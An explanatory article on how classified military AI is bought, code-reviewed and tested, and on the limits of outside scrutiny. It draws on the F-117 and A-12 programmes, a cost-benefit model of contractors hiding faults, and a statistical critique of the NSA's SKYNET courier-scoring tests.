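# Code review and testing of classified military AI, and the limits of outside scrutiny

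## How secret military software is bought, reviewed and tested

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort drone video, match intercepted signals to suspects, propose targets and fly aircraft. Private contractors build much of this software, and military offices buy it. Before soldiers rely on it, engineers should inspect the source code, security officials should decide whether it may run on a military network, and testers should check it first against its specification and then with ordinary users in realistic conditions.

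When a programme is secret, only people with permission can buy, review or test its software. Secrecy matters because an enemy who knows where a detector fails can hide there, but it also leaves fewer people able to find the failure first. It makes outside scrutiny, meaning review by anyone who does not build, buy or command the system, especially hard to arrange. Outside reviewers include people with and without security clearances. An auditor with full access to a secret programme is an outside reviewer, but the contractor's own security team is not.

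The United States publishes more about its military oversight than other countries do, so most of the public evidence is American. The US Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since an order of 5 September 2025.

### The size of the black budget

The black budget is government spending whose purpose, and sometimes amount, is secret. The Pentagon does not publish a total for it, so anyone who wants a figure has to add up budget lines.

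The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) publicly lists the research, development and testing money that the Pentagon requested for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. One line, "Classified Programs", accounts for $58.7 billion of the $343.7 billion total, up from $37.2 billion of $210.4 billion the year before. Secret funding therefore grew by well over half, but its share of the total stayed at 17 or 18 per cent. The Pentagon requested $124.9 billion of the 2027 total outside Congress's annual spending bills, none of it for secret research. Within those bills, the secret share rises from about 22 per cent to about 27 per cent.

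Secret purchases are harder to find in the budget. The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) lists a classified line of $27.2 billion under the Air Force's "other base maintenance and support equipment", next to fuel gear and rescue equipment. That line makes up about four-fifths of the heading. Defence-wide accounts hold another $3.6 billion in classified purchases, and adding the research line brings the total to about $89.5 billion. This is a minimum, because it leaves out any secret purchasing in the remaining accounts and any secret spending on operations and salaries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Black Budget Boom* reported that the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research group, had counted $35.8 billion in classified purchasing and research in the request for 2010. The increase since then is large even after inflation, though the two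 counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of spending.

The Air Force and Space Force account for most classified military spending. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts their joint classified request for 2027 at $74.3 billion, up from $54.6 billion in 2026. (The article's table shows this rise of almost $20 billion, but its text gives only the Air Force's share, nearly $9 billion.) The same budget contains $52.3 billion of "pass-through" money, which the Air Force does not spend itself and which funds other agencies, including secret intelligence programmes. The public figures do not show how much the two sums overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

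The same caution applies to the separate totals for intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the National Intelligence Program pays for work that serves more than one department and for all of the Central Intelligence Agency, while the Military Intelligence Program is the Pentagon's own. The national request is $81.9 billion, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The military request is $50.0 billion in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, up from the $30.9 billion that Newsroom America gives for 2026.

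All the 2027 figures are budget requests. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, reported that the House proposed changes to the weapons funding in September. No public figure separates out software, let alone AI, within the classified budget lines, so nobody without access can say how much of the $89.5 billion pays for trained models.

Officials decide how much the public learns about spending amounts, and they can change that decision. Bertuca (2025) reported in *DOD's decision to classify budget reconciliation spending plan draws concerns* that the Pentagon had classified its plan for spending $150 billion that Congress had granted through a law outside the normal budget, including the whole document on the first $90 billion. Six months later, the Pentagon's budget books included a public column for money from the same law, with $65.5 billion for research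 and $55.6 billion for purchases.

### Who may look

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defines the three levels of ordinary classification by the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To read a classified file, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a work reason to see it, known as the need to know. Somebody who holds the information has to agree that the reason is good enough.

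A special access programme is a classified programme open only to people on its own access list, whatever clearance others hold. A small number of senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense, can create one, and the 2009 order directs them to keep the number of people with access reasonably small. The government acknowledges that some of these programmes exist but keeps their details secret. It does not admit that others exist, and special rules govern what Congress is told about those.

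Suppose 300 government engineers know enough about image recognition to judge a detector, and 100 of them hold Top Secret clearances. If the programme's access list has room for only five, the other 95 cleared engineers cannot review it. The five have probably worked with the programme before, since that is how most people get a need to know. An outside engineer who suspects a problem would have to ask the officials responsible for the programme's progress for access, and she may not know the programme's name.

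Secrecy also means that reviewers work in guarded rooms and on isolated networks. They cannot send a puzzling piece of code to a colleague, they need approval before installing a scanning tool, and their findings stay in those rooms and networks.

A small list does not necessarily produce a bad review. Five excellent reviewers with time, full access and a boss outside the programme may do better than fifty who skim. But with a small list, the quality of the review depends heavily on who the reviewers are and whom they report to, and people elsewhere cannot easily find that out.

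### One system, from contract to use

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a system to pick out mobile missile launchers in drone video, and the US Air Force wants to buy it for $40 million under a special access programme.

A programme office, the military team that runs the purchase, writes the requirements, and a contracting officer signs the contract for the government. They may use a conventional procurement contract, which follows detailed federal rules, or an "other transaction", a looser agreement that Congress authorised so that the Pentagon could get prototypes from companies that avoid those rules. In both cases, law governs how officials commit the money, but what the company must hand over depends largely on what the office negotiates. These terms matter a great deal for a trained model, because if the office buys only the right to use the detector, later reviewers may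 get neither its source code nor its training images. The parties can see the terms, as can anyone else on the access list who has a reason to.

The office also picks a purchasing route, which determines much of the testing. The Defense Science Board, a committee of experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined four routes in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024): one for urgent needs, one for major programmes, one for software, and the middle tier, a fast route meant to prototype or field equipment within about five years. A programme counts as major if it needs more than $525 million for research or $3.065 billion for purchases, in 2020 dollars. The launcher detector falls far below both thresholds. In 2023 the Secretary's own staff oversaw testing for a list of about 270 programmes, and a $40 million piece of software could easily be missing from it.

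The next step is code review, in which people or scanning tools inspect the source code and its third-party components for faults and security holes. The contractor's engineers do most of it while they write the code. Tools search for known patterns, such as a password left in the code or a third-party library with a published flaw, and people read the parts that matter most. The programme office may then bring in a government laboratory or a hired assessor to review the code again. The contractor, the office and the security assessors see the findings. In the defence authorisation act for 2013, Congress told the Pentagon to require automated scanning on its major and national-security systems. Policy and the contract determine whether a person outside the company reads the code, and how much of it.

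Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its specification. The contractor and the buying office run it, usually with a military test centre, such as the 96th Test Wing at Eglin in Florida for the Air Force's weapons and guidance systems. For the detector, testers would play it recorded video and count its errors. The results go to the buying office and the contractor and, for programmes on the oversight list, to the staff of the under secretary for research and engineering. The law requires the under secretary to supervise developmental testing, but departmental policy sets most of the detailed requirements. According to the Defense Science Board, a separate senior post for this oversight had its own statutory basis from 2009 until a reorganisation in 2018.

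The detector then needs an authority to operate, which is a named official's written acceptance of the security risk of running it on a military network. Assessors compile the scan results, the protections in place and a list of unresolved faults. The official reads the package and signs or refuses, often with conditions and an expiry date. The programme office and the people who run the network see the outcome. A 2014 law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, obliges agencies to protect their systems in proportion to the risk, and government-wide and Pentagon policies implement that duty by requiring a signed authorisation. Because the authorisation concerns security, an official can properly sign for a detector that is safe from intruders but mistakes fuel trucks for launchers.

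Operational testing should reveal that mistake. It checks whether typical users can do the mission with the system in realistic conditions, and the result can differ sharply from the developmental one. The detector might meet its specification by finding 90 per cent of launchers with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles. On a day of video with 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers, it would flag 18 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Roughly 85 per cent of its alerts would be wrong, and an analyst would have only a few minutes to check each one, a problem the specification did not cover. The results can also differ because, as the Defense Science Board observes, years may pass between setting the requirements and the last operational tests, while adversaries change what they do. For example, they may repaint the green launchers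 that the detector was built to find.

Each armed service has an independent agency for operational tests. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose organisation is called the test office here, oversees these agencies and reports to the Secretary and to Congress. The law requires operational tests of major programmes before full production, while tests of smaller ones depend more on policy and on the official in charge. The "typical users" who test a special access system have to be on its access list, and the easiest to recruit are the specialists already on it, who know how the system behaves. This is an inference from how access lists work, and the public record does not show how often it happens.

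*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) describes the traditional sequence for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). A system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing, and one that passes is ready to field. A senior acquisition official decides whether to field it, and the commands that will use it learn of the decision. Statute sets conditions for major programmes, and policy sets most of those for smaller ones. The service later declares that a first ordinary unit can use the system effectively and then, sometimes years afterwards, that the system can do everything planned for it.

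AI has often not followed that sequence. The few examples the National Academies committee knew of were additions to systems already in the field, made outside the usual programme process. One was Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply image recognition to drone video. The Maven team searched the military's database of approved requirements for ones that a commercial algorithm could meet, which spared it the long process of writing new ones. The launcher detector could well be introduced the same way, as an upgrade to a video system that passed its own operational test years earlier.

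Monitoring is the last step and has no end date. Users report errors, the programme office collects them, and the contractor, if it is allowed to see the operational video, works on a fix. Government policy calls for continuous monitoring of a system's security, while monitoring whether its answers stay accurate depends mostly on policy and the terms of the contract.

### Why a trained model needs more than code review

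In an ordinary program, people write the rules. If a navigation program turns left too early, an engineer can in principle find the line of code that caused the error, and a second engineer can check the fix by reading it.

The source code of a trained model, by contrast, is a fairly general set of instructions for multiplying and adding numbers. The model detects launchers because of its weights, millions or billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted, a little at a time, until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. With other weights, the same code would sort photographs of dogs. A reviewer can therefore read every line, find no fault, and still not know whether the system can tell a launcher from a crane. Code review remains necessary because the software around the model can have security holes like any other.

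The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) reports that most current AI models do not learn in the field and that the mathematics inside them is predictable, although people sometimes attribute the difficulty of testing them to changes in use. Noise comes from outside, through poor sensors, bad weather and missing data, as it does for every system that senses the world. Many AI models pose a particular problem because no good theory describes how they behave on such inputs, and they can fail abruptly in ways that a person would not expect. Testers who cannot predict the weak points have to look for them by experiment.

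Reviewers start with the data. If the people who labelled the training images called some cranes launchers, the model will make the same mistake. If nearly all the launchers stood in desert, the model may rely on sand to identify them. If frames from the same flight ended up in both the training set and the test set, the test score will overstate the model's accuracy, because some test images are close copies of ones it trained on. Reviewers can't see these problems in the source code. They need the images, the labels and a record of where both came from, and in a secret programme the images may be more tightly protected than the code.

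The National Academies committee thought it certain that a deployed model will meet situations absent from its training data and behave in unexpected ways. It gave the example of a model that mislabels an object because nothing like it was in the training set. The label then feeds into a decision about a target. To check how a model handles changed conditions, testers can use new terrain, another camera, snow or deliberate camouflage, and see where its score drops. They can also make artificial images, or use a digital twin, a virtual copy of a system that engineers keep updated to match the real one. The Defense Science Board cites a count for 2022 in which only 7 per cent of the acquisition programmes under the test office's oversight were developing a digital twin.

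When the contractor updates the detector by retraining it on winter video, most of the weights may change, and with them its behaviour in the desert. A reviewer of ordinary software can compare two versions and concentrate on the lines that differ, but comparing two sets of weights explains very little. Testers therefore have to repeat the old tests along with the new ones, which engineers call regression testing. The National Academies committee expected models to improve as they took in more operational data, but warned that corrupted data, or data poisoned by an enemy, could make them much worse without anyone noticing.

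This makes testing routine rather than a one-time event, so aircraft need equipment to record what their sensors picked up and how the model responded, then send the recordings back to people who can retrain and retest it. The National Academies committee judged in 2023 that the Department of the Air Force was not ready for that pace, and that commercial tools would not solve the problem, since many are designed for a fast, constant connection that units near the front do not have. An access list can only make retraining and retesting harder, because everyone who handles the recordings has to be on it.

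The committee's remedy was for designers, testers and users to work together continuously, far more closely than in traditional testing. There is a strong case for this as a way to catch errors early, but it makes testers less independent of the builders, and operational testing gets much of its value from that independence. In an open programme, other people can partly make up for the loss by repeating a test or asking awkward questions about it. In a special access programme, nearly everyone allowed to know about the work may be on the joint team, leaving few others to check it.

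Some of the National Academies' findings are now out of date. In 2023 its committee reported that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E" (test and evaluation). In 2022 the department had named the operations commander of the wing at Eglin as its chief of AI testing, but the committee thought he lacked the authority to make the changes needed. The Pentagon's general instruction on testing did not mention AI, so it offered only guiding principles.

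The Pentagon filled part of that gap in 2024. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued a framework that separates four kinds of test: the model alone, the model inside the larger system, how people work with it, and the whole system in operational conditions. For the launcher detector, testers would score the model on held-back video, check how the software behaves on the real video network, observe how the analyst handles false alarms, and evaluate the mission itself. In December, the test office added a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

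It is uncertain whether the 2024 framework is still in force. It was guidance from the start, so a programme manager could depart from it without breaking a law, and the Pentagon can replace it without asking Congress. It is safest to read the framework as a record of what the department's own specialists thought adequate testing required in 2024. A programme office's duty to test a model in 2026 has to come from a statute, a current instruction or the contract.

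## Two secret aircraft programmes: the F-117 and the A-12

The F-117 and the A-12 were American stealth aircraft, shaped and coated so that radar could barely detect them. Contractors developed both in special access programmes, and neither involved AI. The F-117 went into service about five years after full development began. The A-12 never flew, and the Navy cancelled its contract in January 1991. Participants, investigators and judges have since published much of what happened inside the two programmes, so more is known about their schedules, reporting and testing under secrecy than is usually known about those of military software.

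### Have Blue and the F-117

In the mid-1970s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, wanted to know how small an aircraft could look on radar. *Pioneers of Stealth*, a history by people who took part, describes a contest in which DARPA had Northrop and Lockheed build large models and measured how much radar energy each reflected. In March 1976 the Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects division, took a 38-foot wooden model to the White Sands range in New Mexico. According to the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *F-117 Development*, the model reflected less than the pole it stood on, so Lockheed had to build a less reflective one. Lockheed won in April, partly because it had a computer program that could predict an aircraft's radar reflection from its shape.

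Lockheed then built two demonstrators under the name Have Blue, each about 40 per cent smaller than the later F-117. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* reports that Lockheed put in $10 million of its own money, and that management of the project moved from DARPA to an Air Force special projects office to tighten security. Flights began in 1977. Engineers used the first aircraft mainly to study how the odd shape handled and the second to measure its radar reflection in flight. Both crashed after mechanical failures, in May 1978 and July 1979, and both pilots survived. By the second crash, the Air Force had ordered the full-size aircraft.

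The F-117 first flew in June 1981, and the first squadron was ready for combat in October 1983. Its testing had serious failures too. In April 1982 the first production aircraft crashed on take-off and badly injured Lockheed's test pilot, because workers had cross-connected sensors that fed the flight controls. Two Air Force pilots died in training crashes in 1986 and 1987. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the aircraft until 1988. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* reports that even the families of the unit's pilots and mechanics had never seen an F-117 up close before its first public showing in April 1990.

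Only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programmes, according to *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026), which also quotes Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, on "the tightest security lid since the atomic bomb".

### The A-12 contract

The Navy wanted the A-12 to replace the A-6 Intruder, its main all-weather attack aircraft, by 1994. In January 1988 it chose General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas over a team of Northrop, Grumman and Vought. The two companies agreed to split the work and any profit or loss about equally. They also agreed to deliver eight test aircraft and to fly the first in June 1990.

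The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives the terms. The target cost was $3.98 billion, and a 10 per cent profit brought the target price to $4.38 billion. The ceiling price, the most the Navy would pay, was $4.78 billion. Below that ceiling, the Navy and the companies would split costs above the target 60 to 40. If the Navy's share was 60 per cent, as is usual, the price would reach the ceiling once costs hit about $4.64 billion, and the companies would pay all costs beyond that.

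Terms like these suit a product that a company has built before, but the A-12 needed large structures of advanced composite material, with which neither company had enough experience. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) adds that the partners were rivals for an Air Force fighter and, according to a Pentagon analyst, would not share technology that could have helped. The partners allowed nine months to get from design to assembly, when fourteen was normal. Late engineering drawings delayed the tools and parts. By the end the aircraft was 8,000 pounds overweight and eighteen months behind schedule. In March 1991 the Pentagon's director of procurement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1991), said it was a mistake to use fixed-price contracts to guarantee the A-12's cost, performance and schedule.

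### Who knew, and when

Pentagon analysts track large contracts by comparing what a company has spent with the planned value of the work it has finished. By late 1990, each dollar spent on the A-12 had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work. At that rate, a job with a target cost of $3.98 billion would cost about $5.6 billion, more than $800 million over the ceiling price. This calculation is rough, but anyone with the monthly cost reports could have done a version of it, and several people did. In the table, each overrun is the amount above the ceiling price.

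| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst gave estimates that ran up to $200 million over | The programme manager sent his superiors a lower figure |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a $500 million overrun and a year's delay | The draft went no further after the Navy Secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition chief disagreed with it |
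| March 1990 | The Pentagon's head of cost management projected an overrun of at least $1 billion | Briefers mentioned it to the Defense Secretary without emphasis |
| 5 April 1990 | A McDonnell estimate put costs above the ceiling | The company left it out of its requests for payment |
| 4 May 1990 | The contractors told the programme manager that they would very probably exceed the ceiling | Navy managers decided not to tell the Navy's acquisition chief |
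| 1 June 1990 | The contractors officially reported a delay and an overrun they could not absorb | The Navy Secretary ordered an inquiry |

Secrecy had its greatest effect on the $1 billion estimate. Abba (2026), who was the Pentagon's senior analyst for contract performance, describes what happened in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*. His office routinely checked the figures on large contracts but could not check the A-12's because the programme was too highly classified. The Office of the Secretary of Defense already held copies of the cost reports under special access rules. On 26 March 1990, during a review of four major aircraft, Abba's office got permission to read them, and one of its analysts called the contract a disaster that same day. Abba's boss, Gary Christle, checked the data and within a day or two reported an overrun of at least $1 billion.

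John Betti, the under secretary who ran Pentagon acquisition, heard the estimate on 4 April and did not press it. He later said he thought Christle was very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Secrecy had kept the analysts out for two years, and their recent arrival then gave officials a reason to discount what they found.

Betti asked the companies instead. On 13 April McDonnell assured him that costs would stay within the ceiling, although one of its own estimates, dated eight days earlier, put them above it. The public record does not show whether the executive who spoke to Betti had seen that estimate. The chief executive of General Dynamics later told investigators he had thought there was a risk of exceeding the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million. According to Abba, the chief executive gave Betti that range during the call, but the Department of Defense Inspector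 General cites the Navy's finding that he told Betti he still expected to finish within the ceiling.

On 26 April Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the programme was sound. The programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, said the contractors admitted their trouble to him on 4 May. But he also told superiors that the contractors had acknowledged on 25 April, the day before Cheney spoke, that they were at or over the ceiling. Elberfeld's superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, did not want to take a problem to the Navy's acquisition chief without a solution. Elberfeld's briefing was cut to two pages and then to one, and he kept quiet at a meeting about buying the first production aircraft. The Navy ordered six for about $1.2 billion on 31 May, and the contractors disclosed the overrun the next day.

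Security rules also gave the company some control over the people checking it. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost specialists visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth. Before leaving, they had to hand their notes to the contractor, which would review them for secrets and send them on. One set disappeared, and the contractor then concluded that it had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that this procedure appeared to follow the rules, but objected to any rule that gave a contractor control over its overseers' work.

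### The Beach inquiry

The Navy Secretary gave the investigation to Chester Paul Beach, the Navy's principal deputy general counsel, whose team questioned witnesses under oath and reported in November 1990. Beach concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the A-12's problems if officials had used them properly. He found that the contractors should have reported that costs would exceed the ceiling, and that Elberfeld had misjudged the risk but had repeatedly warned his superiors of major challenges. Of the two commanders above Elberfeld, one had supervised the contract poorly and the other had failed to pass on what he knew. Abba, who helped implement the inquiry's recommendations, adds that an admiral suppressed bad cost figures so that they would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage.

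Beach's findings suggest that secrecy was not the only cause of the A-12's problems. The Navy's cost analyst and the comptroller's staff could see A-12 data, and both gave warnings in 1989 that their superiors set aside, as managers of open programmes also do. The Air & Space Forces Magazine account lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes, alongside protective Navy officials, timid Pentagon staff and overoptimistic contractors. It also describes how A-12 officials dropped standard reports and passed information by word of mouth, which left gaps in the record that a later audit could not easily fill.

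The record is much clearer about withheld bad news than about skipped tests. No A-12 was ever ready to fly, so there were no flight tests to skip. The nearest equivalent is in the design reviews. GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992), a chronology by Congress's audit office, notes that in December 1989 the Navy accepted the second phase of the critical design review, the detailed check before manufacturing, although the contractors had not finished the work. Beach found that the Navy had also signed off three contract items before they were complete. The companies, with the Navy's approval, "fostered the illusion" that they had passed milestones they had only postponed.

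The punishments were unusual but uneven. The Navy forced one admiral to retire early, and censured and reassigned Calvert and Elberfeld, though Elberfeld stayed on the list for promotion to admiral. Betti resigned in December, after the Pentagon's inspector general told Congress that he should have challenged the contractors' assurances. Abba, who admired Betti, thought this unjust, since Betti had done more than his predecessors to make the Pentagon take costs seriously.

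### Cancellation and the courts

By December 1990 there was no agreed estimate of what the A-12 would cost to develop. GAO recorded estimates of $5.4 billion from the contractors and $7.5 billion from the Navy. A separate Pentagon cost group estimated $10.6 billion, including the government's own costs. On 5 January 1991 the Navy Secretary asked Cheney to rescue the programme. Cheney refused, largely because no one could tell him how much more money it would need. Two days later the Navy terminated the contract for default, holding the companies at fault.

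The companies sued, and secrecy became an issue in court too. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), they had spent $3.88 billion and received $2.68 billion, of which the Navy wanted about $1.35 billion back. They argued that the government had withheld its existing knowledge of how to build stealth aircraft, including the F-117. If that was true, secrecy had denied the A-12's engineers the experience that would have helped them most.

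Secrecy kept the courts from establishing what the government had known. Ten members of the companies' legal team received access to the F-117 and B-2 programmes, four of them at the most sensitive level. In 1993 witnesses disclosed secrets that neither side's lawyers had permission to hear, and copies of the testimony from one session circulated for a month before security officials noticed. The Air Force warned that even simple questions could reveal more. The trial judge stopped the inquiry into the government's knowledge and wrote that, with so many facts hidden, his ruling on it "would be a sham". In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously held that, when secrets prevent a court from judging a plausible defence, it should leave the money where it was on the day of the lawsuit. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the A-12 was cancelled.

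### When hiding a fault pays

A simple calculation shows why a contractor might stay silent. Suppose that reporting a fault would cause a delay costing the company *D*. If the company hides the fault, there is a chance *p* that someone discovers it and imposes a penalty *F*. Hiding it then costs *p* × *F* on average, so a company that cares only about money will hide the fault whenever

*D* > *p* × *F*, or *p* < *D* / *F*.

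If a delay costs $50 million and the penalty is $200 million, hiding pays when the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, the company avoids a $50 million loss by accepting an expected penalty of $20 million.

A short access list lowers *p*. If each reviewer has an independent 3 per cent chance of finding the fault, five reviewers have about a 14 per cent chance between them, and the company would do better to hide it. Twenty reviewers have about a 46 per cent chance, and the company would do better to disclose it. Disclosure becomes the better choice at ten reviewers. Real reviewers are less independent than this, especially if they all come from the same office, and adding reviewers who think alike raises *p* less.

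Beach similarly argued that the A-12 companies had a financial reason to be optimistic. They were short of cash and drew monthly payments of up to 80 per cent of their allowable costs, which the government had to cut once anyone projected a loss. Auditors later found that the government had overpaid them by $227 million, but put the interest it had lost at only $4.2 million. The government recovered the money by lowering payments, so early cash alone is a weak explanation for the silence. The companies also had a production run to protect, which the Navy later priced at more than $60 billion. None of this shows that anyone explicitly calculated the odds.

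The A-12 also shows that the formula is incomplete, because finding a fault is useless if nobody acts on it. Navy analysts found the overrun in 1989 and nothing happened. A better value for *p* is the chance that someone finds the fault multiplied by the chance that the finding reaches a person willing to act. If those are 60 and 30 per cent, *p* is 18 per cent, and hiding the fault is still worthwhile in the example. Navy managers who wanted the A-12 approved had their own reasons to keep the second probability low.

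The penalty is uncertain too. Most observers expected the government to rescue the A-12, as the Navy Secretary proposed. A company that sees an even chance of rescue will treat a $200 million penalty as $100 million, and will then gain on average by hiding if the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent.

A good objection to applying the formula to aircraft is that a delay to the A-12 could be hidden only until its scheduled first flight, when the missing aircraft would reveal the problem. The formula fits software better in this respect, because a contractor can deliver a program on schedule with a serious weakness in it, and the buyer may not notice until the conditions that trigger the weakness occur.

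### Why secrecy did not sink the F-117

The formula seems to predict trouble for the F-117, whose access list was also short. It avoided that trouble partly because its doubtful claim, that an aircraft could be nearly invisible to radar, was easy to check early. DARPA could put Lockheed's model on a pole and compare its radar return with a competitor's. The Have Blue demonstrator repeated the test in flight before the Air Force paid for a fleet. A few people with a radar could settle the question, and Lockheed had little chance of hiding a bad result. The A-12's builders, by contrast, promised a weight, a price and delivery dates for a much larger design that nobody had flown in any form.

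Lockheed also had less reason to hide problems. In a RAND study, *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996) found that the F-117 contract set very few performance requirements and that the programme office had unusual authority to make its own decisions. When an engineer finds that a part is too heavy, an office with that authority can accept the weight or change the design without a long round of approvals. In the formula, this lowers *D*, the penalty for admitting a fault. The engineers also reduced risk by borrowing engines and flight controls from existing aircraft and limiting new design work to the shape and the coating.

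Supporters of secret programmes reasonably argue that secrecy leaves fewer outsiders who can add requirements or demand briefings, and lets a small team concentrate on the aircraft. The F-117 is their best example. Smith and colleagues examined whether such advantages could transfer to ordinary programmes. They concluded that the Pentagon could not, and should not, fully reproduce the F-117's circumstances elsewhere, but that it should use delegated authority and short lists of requirements more widely. If ordinary programmes can adopt both, secrecy may have made them easier to arrange on the F-117 without being essential to them.

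According to the RAND study, both practices need a great deal of trust between the government and the contractor, and many of the controls that the F-117 programme avoided exist because that trust was missing elsewhere. The A-12's managers worked in secrecy but did not have good grounds for such trust. The Beach inquiry recommended, among other things, fixing the gaps in oversight that security rules had created. Rich, who had more reason than most to defend secret development, similarly argued in his memoirs that secrecy should protect the technology but should not be used to cover up mistakes or keep outside agencies from looking.

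## SKYNET and Lavender: secret suspect-scoring software and its tests

Software that scores people as likely militants is hard to test because testers seldom know for certain who the militants are. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, faced this problem when it built SKYNET to search Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Israeli army also faced it with Lavender, which it reportedly used to mark suspected militants in Gaza.

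Intelligence services developed both programs, so no contractor had a production run to protect. The SKYNET test results became public through leaked slides, which describe the tests in detail but contain little about what happened to people with high scores. Lavender became public through officers' testimony, which covers its use at length but its testing only briefly.

### What SKYNET looked for

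Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, passed the slides to journalists, and the American news site The Intercept (2015) published two sets of them with an article. The first set, the NSA's *SKYNET*, dates from June 2012 and concerns couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts had attributed a few phones to known couriers and wanted to find other phones whose owners behaved the same way.

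The analysts worked from metadata, the records of who called whom, when, and through which phone mast, but not what they said. According to the second set, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), the records came from major Pakistani telephone companies. It also lists behaviour the analysts considered suspicious, such as regular trips between Peshawar and Lahore, a phone that only receives calls, and frequent changes of SIM card or handset. Most people who do any one of these things are innocent, but the analysts hoped that few innocent people did several of them.

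The analysts turned each phone's records into 80 numbers, called features, which measured things like how widely the phone travelled. Their first detector averaged the couriers' features and ranked other phones by how close their features were to that average. It did badly. When set to catch half the couriers, it also flagged 20 per cent of ordinary phones, or 43 per cent when the analysts used only the "outgoing" features.

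A method called a random forest did far better. It combines many decision trees, each of which classifies a phone through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it used more than 30 masts last month or made fewer than five calls. A single tree tends to fit its examples too closely, and its predictions for new ones tend to be erratic, so the method builds each tree from a random part of the data and averages the trees' results into a score. Someone then chooses a cut-off, and the program flags every phone that scores above it. A higher cut-off flags fewer innocent people but misses more couriers.

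### Seven known couriers

The analysts had seven courier phones. They trained the program on six of them and on 100,000 phones drawn at random from Pakistan, then checked how the seventh scored. They did this seven times, leaving out a different courier phone each time. They could not check whether any of the random phones belonged to couriers, so they assumed that none did. At a cut-off that missed half the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones.

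The analysts had only seven examples, so they searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", pulled out the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. When they added these phones to the training data, the false-positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

In a test on 100,000 phones, 0.18 per cent is 180 phones and 0.008 per cent is eight. A count as small as eight can vary widely by chance. A standard 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 0.003 to 0.016 per cent, so the third decimal place carries little information.

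The miss rate of one half is far less certain, and it can't be exact, because there were only seven couriers. If the program missed three of them, the same kind of interval for the true miss rate runs from about 10 to 82 per cent. Even that range assumes the seven were a fair sample of all couriers, which is very doubtful.

The extra training data did not improve every result. On a measure that gives most credit for placing a hidden courier at the very top of the ranking, the score fell from about 1/10 to 1/14. The analysts' closing slide gives the improved false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent alongside the earlier version's ranking score of about 1/10. This may have been carelessness in slides that the analysts called preliminary, but a reviewer from outside the team would probably have asked about the mismatch.

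### The base-rate sum

The NSA ran the program on about 55 million phones. At a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent, it would wrongly flag 99,000 of them, and at 0.008 per cent, 4,400. The number of people wrongly flagged would be somewhat lower, because some people carry more than one phone.

Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, gave the 99,000 figure but put the lower one at 15,000 because they applied 0.008 per cent to Pakistan's whole population of about 192 million. The correct figure for the phones that the NSA scanned is 4,400.

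Whether 4,400 false alarms is a lot depends on how many real couriers are in the data, which statisticians call the base rate. If *N* is the number of phones, *C* the number that belong to couriers, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers is

*C*(1 − *m*) / [*C*(1 − *m*) + (*N* − *C*)*f*].

Nobody outside the intelligence services knows *C*, and the services may not know it either. The table uses three invented values for *C*, with 55 million phones and a miss rate of 50 per cent.

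| Couriers' phones in the data | Couriers flagged | Share of flags that are correct at 0.18% | Share of flags that are correct at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

If there were 1,000 couriers, nine out of ten flags would still be wrong at the better of the two rates. Al-Qaeda's senior leaders probably employed far fewer than 10,000 couriers.

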